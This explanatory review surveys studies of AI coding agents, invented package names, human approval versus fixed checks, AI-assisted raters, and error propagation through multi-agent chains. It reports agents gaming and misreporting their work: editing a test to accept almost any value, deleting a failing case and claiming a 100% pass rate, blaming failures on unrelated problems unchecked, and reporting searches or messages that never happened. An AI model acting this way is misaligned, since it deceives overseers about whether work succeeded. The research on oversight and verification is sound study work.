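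In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing self-test, the agent attributed the failure to an unrelated or pre-existing problem. It had run the same test on the earlier code to check this in only 23 of those 321. Many of the explanations may have been right, since nearly half of the stages passed the hidden tests anyway, but a programmer reading them had no way to tell which.

An agent that can edit tests can hide a failure. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes an agent that replaced a test requiring the value 5 with one that accepted almost any value. In another set of tests, the agent deleted a case it could not get to pass, then reported a 100% pass rate for the rest.

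Programmers can guard against wrong model output by reading the tests, but they are not very good at it. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge model-written assertions, which are statements of what must be true when the code runs. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both cases. Plain-language explanations did not help overall.

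A more mechanical safeguard is to break the code on purpose and see whether any test fails. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends this particularly when one agent has written everything. In the class-times task, a programmer could start with correct code and change "less than" to "less than or equal to". If every test still passes, none of them covers back-to-back classes. But this method cannot expose a misreading shared by the code and the tests. If both wrongly ignore refunds, a test that expects $50 will fail when someone changes the code to subtract them, so it will look like a good test.

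### Invented package names

Programmers build on packages, ready-made pieces of code that other people publish in public registries. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama et al., USENIX Security 2025) examined 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code generated by 16 models. The average share of named packages that did not exist was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

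Recent models still invent package names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. All five invented 104 of the same names, so a second model's agreement is weak evidence that a package is real. Asking the same model again is not a much better check, because Spracklen and colleagues found in *Package Hallucinations* (2025) that about 45% of the invented names came back every time they repeated the prompt.

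The text surrounding a coding agent's error gives a programmer little sign that anything is wrong. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) asked 17 models for help with a nonexistent package, and 16 treated it as real. One supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip.

The package installer checks only whether the name exists in the registry. If there is no such package, the installation fails and the programmer discovers the mistake. If there is one, the installer downloads and accepts it, although nobody may have inspected it and it may have nothing to do with what the model described. Someone may also register an invented name later. Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov followed, people had registered 25 within about six months.

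A company can close this gap by allowing installations only from a list of packages that someone has examined:

1. The agent asks to install a package.
2. The installer looks for the name on the company's list.
3. If the name is missing, the installation stops.
4. Someone finds out what the package is and who maintains it before adding it to the list.

An invented name fails at the second step, even if someone has since published a package under it. Spracklen and colleagues warn that a list of every name in the public registry would not give this protection, because it shows only that a package exists. They recommend that a person verify each new package, and note that a company's own collection is only as reliable as its inspections. Letting the model look up package information while it writes code helps but does not replace these checks. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package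 Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), such lookups reduced the share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5% across eight models.

### Human approval or fixed rules

With an approved list, a person makes one careful decision about each package and a program enforces it. Many coding agents instead ask the user to approve actions one at a time. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents designed this way weaken the abilities people need to supervise them. Users get a stream of requests and more material than they can read, so they begin to approve by habit. They also get less practice, because the agent does the work that would have maintained their skills. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which a more capable system leaves its operator less prepared for its failures.

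Mitchell and colleagues also suspect a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to approve.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in friction, such as having users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or verify explicitly before the agent does something consequential. They also want developers to group related changes for review. They ask employers to plant errors, schedule breaks, rotate staff, and have people regularly work without AI. They say nobody who benefits from an approval should give it. They also suggest that employers watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, though they acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance.

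Skilled programmers found more faults in the silent-defect experiment, which supports part of this argument but does not show that agents erode skill. Participants who often delegated work to agents did no worse than the others, although a single session with 36 people could easily miss a gradual decline. Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite for such a decline is self-reported or comes from other activities, such as essay writing, and they present the feedback loop as a possibility. Their remedies have a mixed record. Planted targets raised catch rates in laboratory searches, but answering first did not protect the physicians who classified heart sounds.

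Others would replace most human approvals with deterministic checks, which always return the same result for the same input. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) proposes tests so rigorous that nobody has to read every line of code, provided that the tests compare outcomes with the real state of the system and that the coding agent did not write them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for actions, in which fixed rules block dangerous actions and approve low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest.

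Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and a tired reviewer who sees them all stops four. Now suppose rules automatically approve 950 actions, including two harmful ones. The reviewer sees the other 50, of which eight are harmful, and has time to stop six. The share of harmful actions among those reviewed has risen from 1% to 16%, and research on rare targets suggests that this alone would help the reviewer catch them. If the reviewer still stops three-quarters of the harmful actions they see, using the rules stops more harmful actions overall as long as the rules approve no more than four of the ten.

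The best evidence for outside checks comes from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), a study at Amazon. It tested ten coding agents on 280 series of 20 requests, in which each request built on the code from the one before. Agents completed 95% of individual requests but only 51% of the full series. Much of that gap would be expected even if mistakes didn't affect later requests, because 20 independent requests at 95% would all succeed only 36% of the time. But undetected mistakes also contributed, since the same request failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often when it built on an agent's unnoticed mistake than when it built on the original developers' code.

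When the agent received a message that verification had failed and had one chance to repair the code, completion rose from 51% to 59%, but the repairs broke working features in some series. Another model would have been a poor source for that message, since models asked whether finished code was correct were right 53% of the time. That figure does not cover reviewers that also see reports from other tools.

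The signal in this experiment came from tests that human developers wrote for features they had already built. Cuadron and Gupta accept that few agent users will write a test for every request. Without such tests, a deterministic check can miss as much as the one in the silent-defect experiment, which passed every faulty function in that condition. None of these studies compares fixed rules with human approval on the same agent actions, so the size of the advantage in ordinary work is unknown.

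The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Mitchell and colleagues also favour automatic checks for anything that needs no judgement, and limits on what an agent may do without permission. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* takes a middle position, in which people make decisions at set points chosen by how risky an action is and how easy it is to undo. The camps still disagree about whether people who see only the difficult cases will stay skilled enough to judge them.

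A company that moves to fixed approval rules also needs to check which actions those rules allow. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions. The other 80% would have trouble telling how many harmful actions their rules had approved.

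## People judging AI answers with AI help

A programmer can run an agent's code to see whether it works, but no such test shows whether an AI's message is honest or a task is safe for a household robot. AI developers rely on people to judge outputs like these, and use the judgements to train and monitor their models. As outputs get longer and harder to judge, developers have good reason to give the judges AI help, but that help may repeat the errors the judges are supposed to catch.

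In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested people's judgements with and without AI help on 3,957 questions with known answers. They recruited 416 people online, who made 35,613 judgements. Each question received nine judgements, three without help and three with each of two kinds of help. Some questions asked whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive, whether a robot should refuse a task, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Others tested factual knowledge and reasoning. The researchers left out question sets that models already answered well, so the error rates are higher than in most ordinary use.

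For the first kind of help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason. Raters saw the answers in random order and without the model's confidence, so they could not simply pick the one with the highest confidence.

For the second kind, Gemini 3 Flash split each question into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. Raters could edit those answers and had to supply the missing ones. Gemini then split up whatever was still unresolved or combined the answers into a final response for the rater to review. This was meant to direct raters to the uncertain parts, but on 1,227 questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions. It measured its confidence by answering a subtask several times and checking how often the answers agreed, so a mistake it made every time counted as a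 confident answer.

### Opportunity and risk

Shi and colleagues took the most common answer among a question's three raters as the committee's answer, and compared it with the answer the model gave on its own. They define two measures:

- **Opportunity** is the share of all questions that the committee gets right and the model gets wrong.
- **Risk** is the share that the committee gets wrong and the model gets right.

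They also report the committee's accuracy separately for the questions the model got wrong and those it got right. The table uses these figures to show what happened to Sonnet's candidate answers per 1,000 questions.

| | Committee without help | Committee with candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 498 | 546 |
| Only the committee right (opportunity) | 127 | 71 |
| Only Sonnet right (risk) | 155 | 107 |
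| Both wrong | 220 | 276 |
| Committee right in total | 625 | 617 |

The committee's overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But its accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 percentage points on those Sonnet got right. The subtasks had a similar effect. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

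Both kinds of help made people much worse at catching the model's errors, even though the candidate answers had little effect on overall accuracy and the subtasks raised it slightly. Overall accuracy is a fair way to judge the help if people are answering the questions themselves, but not if their job is to catch the model's errors.

The effects varied widely between tasks. Candidate answers and subtasks each raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when to treat groups of people differently. But candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on factual questions that called for a web search, probably in part because the model that wrote the answers could not search. Committees correctly judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans for a robot without help, 81.2% with candidate answers, and 84.9% with subtasks.

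Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational. They collected the three sets of judgements in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so the raters may have differed. Only 11 people made the unaided judgements about robots, and a few unusually careful ones could account for much of that gap. Differences between raters explain the overall pattern less convincingly, because weaker raters would probably also have done worse on the questions the model got right, but the aided raters did better on those. The study also can't show which kind of help is worse, since each came from a different model.

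The researchers corrected two faults in the data that would have distorted the comparison further. Leftover judgements from an earlier collection gave some unaided committees about seven members instead of three, which made them look more accurate. A program that read the answers to the cultural questions discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because of their formatting, but almost none of the answers given with subtasks.

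### How the help misled raters

When the model's favourite candidate was wrong and another was right, only 11% of raters who picked a listed candidate chose the right one on the deception questions, and 16% on the questions about which reply a user preferred. Both kinds of question had two possible answers, so guessing would have given about 50%. Raters did not know which candidate the model favoured, which suggests that the reasons persuaded them, though some would have made the same mistake alone.

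In one question about deception, for example, an AI assistant had told a user that eating disorders were "statistically less likely" for their demographic, which implied that the user was male. It then said it had no information about the user's gender. The AI help given to raters described this second message as truthful without qualification, but introduced the correct reading with "one could argue". All three unaided raters recognised the deception, while two of the three aided raters chose the wrong answer.

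The subtasks could mislead people because they looked like separate evidence but all came from the same model. For one pair of replies, Gemini's subtasks were to decide which reply showed more empathy, whether the two shared the same text, and which was better overall. Gemini also filled in every answer, and all three raters ended up with its wrong choice.

AI help can also cause errors even when no one adopts the model's answer. On a question about a Danish film director, Gemini's final answer was right, but the raters saw only its subtasks. Each rater started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and they arrived at three different wrong directors.

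### Choosing between people and the model

If people and models make different mistakes, a company could collect both answers and choose between them. An ideal selector would be right whenever either source was right. With Sonnet and unaided committees, this selector would score 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. With committees that had seen the candidate answers, it would score only about 72%, because those committees corrected fewer of Sonnet's errors.

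The ideal selector depends on knowing whether Sonnet or the committee is right, which a real selector can only estimate. A real selector improves on Sonnet only if it switches to the committee on more of the 127 questions that only the committee got right than of the 155 that only Sonnet got right.

Shi and colleagues tried three kinds of rule. One chose whichever source was more confident, another used the committee when the model's confidence fell below a cutoff, and the third predicted from both confidences which source would be right. They tested the rules across 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure, adjustment and type of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, it averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

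Across all the test questions, some rules for choosing between Sonnet and unaided committees raised accuracy from 67.0% to about 68%, though an ideal selector would have reached 79.1%. With Gemini, one rule correctly chose the committee's answer on 86 of the 418 questions that only the committee got right, but it also overruled nearly 60 of Gemini's correct answers. Another rule always chose Gemini and so missed all 418.

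The main difficulty is that confidence is a weak guide to which answers are right. If you pick one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet at random, the right one has the higher stated confidence about 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The figure is 68% for Gemini and 64% for agreement among committee members.

Better calibration does not necessarily show which answers are wrong. If an invoice reader gives every amount the same confidence score, that score can match its overall accuracy without separating correct amounts from incorrect ones. Calibration measured over all questions can also hide overconfidence on some tasks and underconfidence on others. After adjustment, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 4 to 9 points for all question sets combined, but 14 to 18 points within individual sets.

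Even a reliable sign that the model is unsure would not show that people know better. When Sonnet gave inconsistent answers, only the committees were right on 33 cultural questions, and only Sonnet was right on 17. On reasoning questions, the counts were 11 for the committees and 17 for Sonnet. The rules also missed errors that the model made consistently. On unsafe robot tasks, a rule based on consistency kept Sonnet's wrong answer 39 times when the committee was right, because all five of Sonnet's attempts had agreed.

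### Why people still add something

Unaided committees were slightly less accurate than either model, yet they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight question sets. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two models. Each source was wrong about 34% of the time, so the joint-miss formula implies that a committee and a model would both be wrong on about 21% of questions, and two models on about 25%. The measured rates are very close to these. An ideal selector, which picks the correct answer whenever either source has it, would reach 78.1% to 79.1% accuracy with a committee and a model, compared with 74.9% with the two models.

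People and models differed in recognisable ways. On one set of robot tasks, committees correctly refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that committees accepted. Rules based on such patterns may not carry over to other tasks. Shi and colleagues gave a language model rules drawn from an earlier study of where people did better, and asked it to assign each question to people or AI. On average, this was no more accurate than using AI alone.

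In the earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Choosing between the human and model answers by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, which was not a statistically significant gain. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

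### Showing evidence without a verdict

Choosing by confidence worked better in a narrower task. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared how accurately people and an AI system with a search engine checked 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The AI was right on 87.7% of them and the majority of human raters on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy was 60.5% and the raters' was 71.3%. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This worked because the AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated and people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on those sentences.

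Jain and colleagues then compared nine kinds of help on the low-confidence sentences. Showing raters the AI's verdict, evidence and reasoning helped most when the verdict was right, but made raters significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Showing only search results and selected quotations avoided this trade-off. With this evidence, raters were 79.3% accurate when the AI's hidden verdict was right, compared with 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were 64.0% accurate with the evidence and 61.5% without it, which was not a significant difference.

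This fits the idea that people need something to check an answer against. A quotation from a website can contradict the AI's conclusion, but a reason written to support that conclusion rarely will. The raters still depended on the AI to find the quotations, so it could mislead them by leaving out relevant ones.

With this evidence, and a majority vote among raters on the low-confidence sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of the gain over 89.3% may have come from practice, because raters from earlier rounds could return. In a later round with more experienced raters, evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing raters the verdict with its reasoning and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help. A company that introduces such help therefore needs to keep measuring whether it works, even after a successful first trial.

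### Whether people simply defer to machines

Shi's raters and the physicians in Qazi's trial might have followed wrong suggestions from a person just as readily. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers by changing only the label on the same error.

Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed either to a colleague or to an algorithm. A list showed which of the student's five answers were right. The suggested mark was too harsh in one version, where four answers were right and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the other, where one was right and the fair mark was 2. Each teacher then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

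| Suggested mark | Average distance, colleague's label | Average distance, algorithm's label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.384 | 1.584 | +0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Too lenient | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from an algorithm. The paper reports this as a 22% larger gap, based on the adjusted difference, but the raw averages differ by 14%. The label made no significant difference for the lenient mark, although the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

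The algorithm's label did not weaken teachers' corrections in both directions, as it should have if they simply deferred to machines. Teachers also left much of the error uncorrected when the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's. A teacher who kept the suggested 5 would have been three points off, so the average correction removed only about half of the harsh error under either label, and less of the lenient error. Some of the remaining error may reflect the teachers' own marking habits, because no group marked the work without a suggestion.

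Goulas and colleagues attribute the result for harsh marks mainly to teachers seeing the algorithm as more competent. That explanation is doubtful, since they also report that teachers rated human graders as more able in both versions. The teachers gave these ratings after marking, so the ratings may partly reflect the marks they had just given.

People can also rely on AI too little. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to estimate the chance that fictional patients had a urinary tract infection. The physicians then saw either a dipstick result (a familiar urine test) or a prediction from an AI tool, and revised their estimates. Both had the same stated accuracy, detecting 80% of infections and correctly clearing 60% of uninfected patients.

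Physicians changed their estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average after a dipstick result, but by 41% less after an AI prediction. Of those shown AI predictions, 34.1% largely ignored them, compared with 6.7% of those shown dipstick results. Some caution was reasonable, because the AI used patients' medical histories, some of which the physicians had already considered. But this would not easily explain why so many made almost no use of the predictions.

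The physicians also gave too little weight to the AI's negative predictions. At the stated accuracy, a 50% chance of infection should rise to 67% after a positive result and fall to 25% after a negative one, so the negative result is more informative. The physicians accounted for this when using the dipstick but not when using the AI, and they prescribed antibiotics more often after negative AI predictions than after negative dipstick results.

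In a second set of cases, physicians saw both the AI result and the dipstick result. Some learned that the AI had already taken the dipstick result into account, so the dipstick added little or nothing. They still changed their estimates almost as much as physicians who believed the two sources were independent. A person can therefore trust an AI too little and still count the same evidence twice.

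In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either a radiologist or AI alone. A hospital that did this would still need a reliable way to decide which cases to give to each.

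## Chains of language models that pass errors along

In many automated pipelines, one language model's output goes to another, which often receives only that text. Companies chain models this way to divide up long tasks, so that one collects facts, another analyses them and a third writes the report. An error by the first can reach the report even if every later model does its own job well.

Suppose three successive checks miss shares m₁, m₂ and m₃ of the errors. If their misses are independent, the share that escapes all three is

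m₁ × m₂ × m₃.

Three checks that miss 20%, 30% and 50% of errors would together let through 3% if they missed errors independently. More errors escape if the checks tend to miss the same ones, which can happen when they use the same model, lack the same source document or misread the same number format. The formula then works only if m₂ is the share missed among errors that got past the first check, and m₃ the share missed among those that got past both.

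A wrong figure that no check flags may still not reach the final output, because a later model may happen to leave it out. A later model may also keep a wrong figure that a check flagged.

### A wrong figure becomes an approved conclusion

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tracked errors through a chain of four agents that answered questions about company finances. A Researcher took figures from official filings, an Analyst did calculations with them, a Writer turned the results into a short report, and a Reviewer checked the report for internal consistency. Only the Researcher saw the filings. All four agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

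After the Researcher had finished, a program altered two or three of its figures for each of 140 questions, 346 in all. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. The paper illustrates what can happen next with Boeing's cost of goods sold:

1. The Researcher's text gives the cost as $71.2 billion, when the correct figure is $63.1 billion.
2. The Analyst calculates that the cost rose by 8.3% in a year.
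3. The Writer reports that Boeing faced "significant cost headwinds" and links them to supply-chain disruptions.
4. The Reviewer approves the analysis as well structured and soundly reasoned.

At the first step, anyone with the filing could find the error by looking up one number. At the second, they would also have to redo the calculation. An 8.3% rise to $71.2 billion implies about $65.7 billion the year before, so the same calculation with the correct figure would have given a fall of about 4%. The Writer then supplied a cause for the rise, which made it more believable without adding any evidence. (The example is probably an illustration rather than one of the 346 errors, since it changes the cost by only 12.8%.)

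Singh and Pawar tested two ways of detecting the errors at each stage. GPT-4o, a larger model, read the text without the filings and flagged whatever looked suspicious. A simple program compared the numbers with the correct ones.

| Text examined | Caught by GPT-4o | Caught by the number matcher | Caught by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
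| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's final version | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

More than half of the fall in GPT-4o's catch rate happened at the first handoff, where figures turned into calculations. The Reviewer's editing made little difference.

Both methods missed the same 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%) in the final version, but some of these may no longer have been in the text. All the percentages include any errors that had disappeared by then, and in a later experiment about four in ten disappeared without any check. Singh and Pawar also do not report how many correct figures GPT-4o flagged, so it may have reached 72% partly by flagging many figures, correct or not.

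### Checking at every handoff or only at the end

In that later experiment, Singh and Pawar ran the chain on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in three versions. The first had no checks, and the second had a number matcher after the last agent. The third had a matcher at each of the three handoffs, which flagged the wrong figures and gave the next agent the correct ones.

| | No check | Check at the end | Check at each handoff |
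|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors left in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than its method. The handoff checks clearly worked, but comparing them with the final check is an unfair test of timing, because no agent came after the final check to correct the errors it flagged. Its 58.4% is therefore just the unchecked chain's result with some random variation. In the first experiment, a similar matcher flagged 67.1% of the errors at the last stage, so a final check that could send the report back might have removed many of them.

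The quality scores need the same caution. The final check changed nothing in the reports, yet they scored 0.28 points higher than the unchecked ones, which suggests that scores can vary that much by chance. Reports from the chain with handoff checks scored 0.23 points lower than the unchecked ones, a smaller difference that could also be chance. The scorer also had no access to the filings, so it could give a high score to a coherent report about a false figure.

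In 87 of the 266 cases where a handoff check flagged an error, the report left out the wrong figure without giving the correct one. The survival measure appears to be based only on the wrong figure itself, so a report that dropped the $71.2 billion but kept the 8.3% rise would probably count as free of that error.

The checks compared figures against values already known to be correct. A company would have to get those values from the filings in a way that does not repeat the Researcher's mistakes. If a person does this, checking early means spending time on many figures that never reach the report. Suppose the Researcher extracts 100 figures, the report uses 20, and each takes two minutes to look up. Checking at the first handoff takes 200 minutes. Checking at the end takes 40, but only if each figure still has its source attached and the checker can send the report back for new calculations.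 Singh and Pawar did not test handoffs that include sources. Judge Wingate's rule that drafts must include a copy of every cited case similarly keeps sources with the work being checked.

### Why the escape rates do not give the survival rate

The three handoff checks flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the planted errors and missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. Multiplying the miss rates gives 10.6%, but 16.2% of the errors remained in the final reports. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to errors that the checks missed because an agent had rounded a number, changed its unit or written it differently.

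That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the multiplication also assumes that the checks miss errors independently. The first check missed 85 of the 346 errors. If the misses had been independent, the other two checks would have caught about 48 of those 85, but they caught only five. Most of the errors they flagged were ones that the first check had already flagged and the next agent had kept. A matcher that cannot match "71200" in a table of millions to $71.2 billion will miss the figure wherever it appears, so format differences are themselves a reason the checks miss the same errors.

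Therefore, 80 errors (23.1%) got past all three checks, more than twice the predicted share. Only 56 errors (16.2%) remained in the final reports, so at least 24 of the 80 disappeared unflagged. In the chain without checks, 136 of the 346 errors disappeared unflagged.

The escape rates also exaggerate how quickly errors become undetectable. Singh and Pawar calculated each rate from all 346 errors, although agents had removed many of them before the later checks. The last column of this table corrects for that, assuming the checks flagged only errors still in the text.

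| Handoff | Errors still in the text | Flagged, as a share of all errors | Flagged, as a share of those still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to Analyst | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| Analyst to Writer | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| Writer to Reviewer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

By this calculation, the second check worked nearly as well as the first, and the third still flagged more than 40% of the errors it could have found.

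Singh and Pawar's results weaken their advice that the first check is worth more than the other two combined. Agents often ignored the first warning, since 70.2% of the errors were still in the Analyst's text. The share fell to 24.6% after the second check, while in the unchecked chain it fell only from 92.2% to 65.9% between the same two stages. Repeating the warning may therefore account for much of this drop, but Singh and Pawar did not test the first check alone.

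### When later agents correct earlier ones

A model can sometimes recognise its own error when it is shown the claim separately. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues studied models that gave a wrong answer and then made false claims to explain it. When the researchers presented these claims separately, GPT-3.5 identified 67% of its own as incorrect, GPT-4 87% and LLaMA 2 94%. A chain in which each model reconsiders the answer could therefore remove errors as well as pass them along.

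In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or three models in turn answer prompts on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each model saw the original prompt and all the earlier answers. In 250 chains of three models, a score for factual inconsistency, where 0 is best and 1 is worst, fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy, measured separately, fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

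To calculate the inconsistency score, Jamshidi and colleagues split each answer into single claims, compared these with a set of reference facts and had a language model judge them. A true claim that is missing from the reference facts can count as unsupported, so a model can improve its score by saying less. They also followed individual claims from one answer to the next, and classed 35.2% as corrected, 19.4% as weakened, 21.3% as keeping their error and 7.3% as getting worse. Another 11.4% disappeared, and 3.8% were true claims that the next model distorted or needlessly removed.

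The main result also doesn't separate the effect of a model's position in the chain from the effect of which model it is. GPT-5.3 always answered first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third, so the last answer may have scored better because LLaMA wrote it. Jamshidi and colleagues partly addressed this by testing all six orders of the three models. GPT-5.3 had an average inconsistency score of 0.418 when it answered first, and 0.326 or 0.338 when it answered last. That improvement is a little over half as large as the one in the main result, and it cannot come from a change of model. GPT-5.3's accuracy hardly changed, from 0.792 when it answered first to 0.789 or 0.791 when it answered last. The small drop in accuracy in the main result therefore seems to come mostly from ending the chain with LLaMA rather than from passing the answer along.

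Even so, the chain was not the most accurate arrangement. A single model that first retrieved relevant documents reached 0.815.

These results are compatible with the Snowball study because the later models had different information. Jamshidi's models received the prompt and had probably been trained on text about photosynthesis, so they could compare an earlier answer with that information. Singh and Pawar's Analyst did not receive the filing, and its training data was unlikely to include that company's costs. A chain can correct an error if a later step has its own evidence, whether from training or from a document.

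### What a 17-fold amplification measures

Changing how agents are connected may also limit errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, reported that independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for agents under a central coordinator. The 17.2-fold figure cannot mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because a single agent already failed 53% of the tasks.

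Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a summary of the study, describes the measure as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. The revised paper instead defines it as the extra computing work caused by coordination failures. Kim and colleagues estimated this from the text agents produced while working, and set the single agent's value at 1.0. They also define a more direct measure, an arrangement's failure rate divided by the single agent's. The table gives this ratio, calculated from their average success rates over 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark.

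| Arrangement | Reported amplification | Tasks failed | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 63.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate with each other | 7.8 | 52.3% | 0.98 |
| Coordinator, with messages between agents | 5.1 | 54.8% | 1.03 |
| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 53.7% | 1.01 |

Independent agents failed about 18% more often than a single agent, and the other arrangements did about as well as one agent. The paper itself gives a range of roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The amplification factor did not significantly predict performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the arrangements.

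The independent agents worked side by side without seeing each other's answers, and a final step joined the answers without comparing them. Errors reached the output because no step checked for them, not because they grew along a chain, so 17.2 is not a multiplier for each handoff.

The coordinator reviewed the agents' work before combining it. Agents overlooked something already established at a rate of 8.3% with a coordinator and 24.1% when they worked independently. The coordinator's effect on the final result depended on the task. On financial analysis, where agents could study filings, news and operations separately, a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, it lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. Every arrangement had the same total computing budget, so messages between agents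 left less of it for the task.

### Where errors enter long runs

Agents that work for many steps also pass errors to themselves through notes, plans and earlier messages. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced this in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. They had Claude, Anthropic's model, read each run in full and find the earliest error that led to the failure.

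In the 88 runs from the larger of two public collections, errors entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible only after another two-thirds of the run. In 42% of all 95 runs, the original error was a bad decision despite adequate information. In another 26%, an agent invented information, such as a fact or the result of a search it never made. Some agents passed a made-up placeholder to a tool and then accepted the tool's report of success.

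In 71 runs, the error first affected the agents' record of the task, such as a plan, a list of facts or a belief about what a web page showed. In 74 runs, agents kept wrong information and reused it. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a separate run, in which an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner" and sent its question to somebody else. It started each of the remaining 81 turns from the stored belief that it had asked Alex, and reported that it was waiting for a reply.

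In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

These figures make agents look worse at correcting themselves than they are, because the sample contains only failures. Agents that notice contrary evidence and fix their errors often succeed, so their runs are left out. The same bias affects the finding that no response to a detected problem fully removed the wrong information. The sample still shows how recovery fails. Agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the trouble, so they soon got stuck again.

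Wang and colleagues also had Claude judge which safeguards could have seen each error and reached the information it affected.

| Safeguard | Failed runs it would have reached |
|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
| A fixed statement of the task and its limits, set at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the actual files, pages or systems | 43% |
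| Rules for stopping a run that is getting nowhere | 40% |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |

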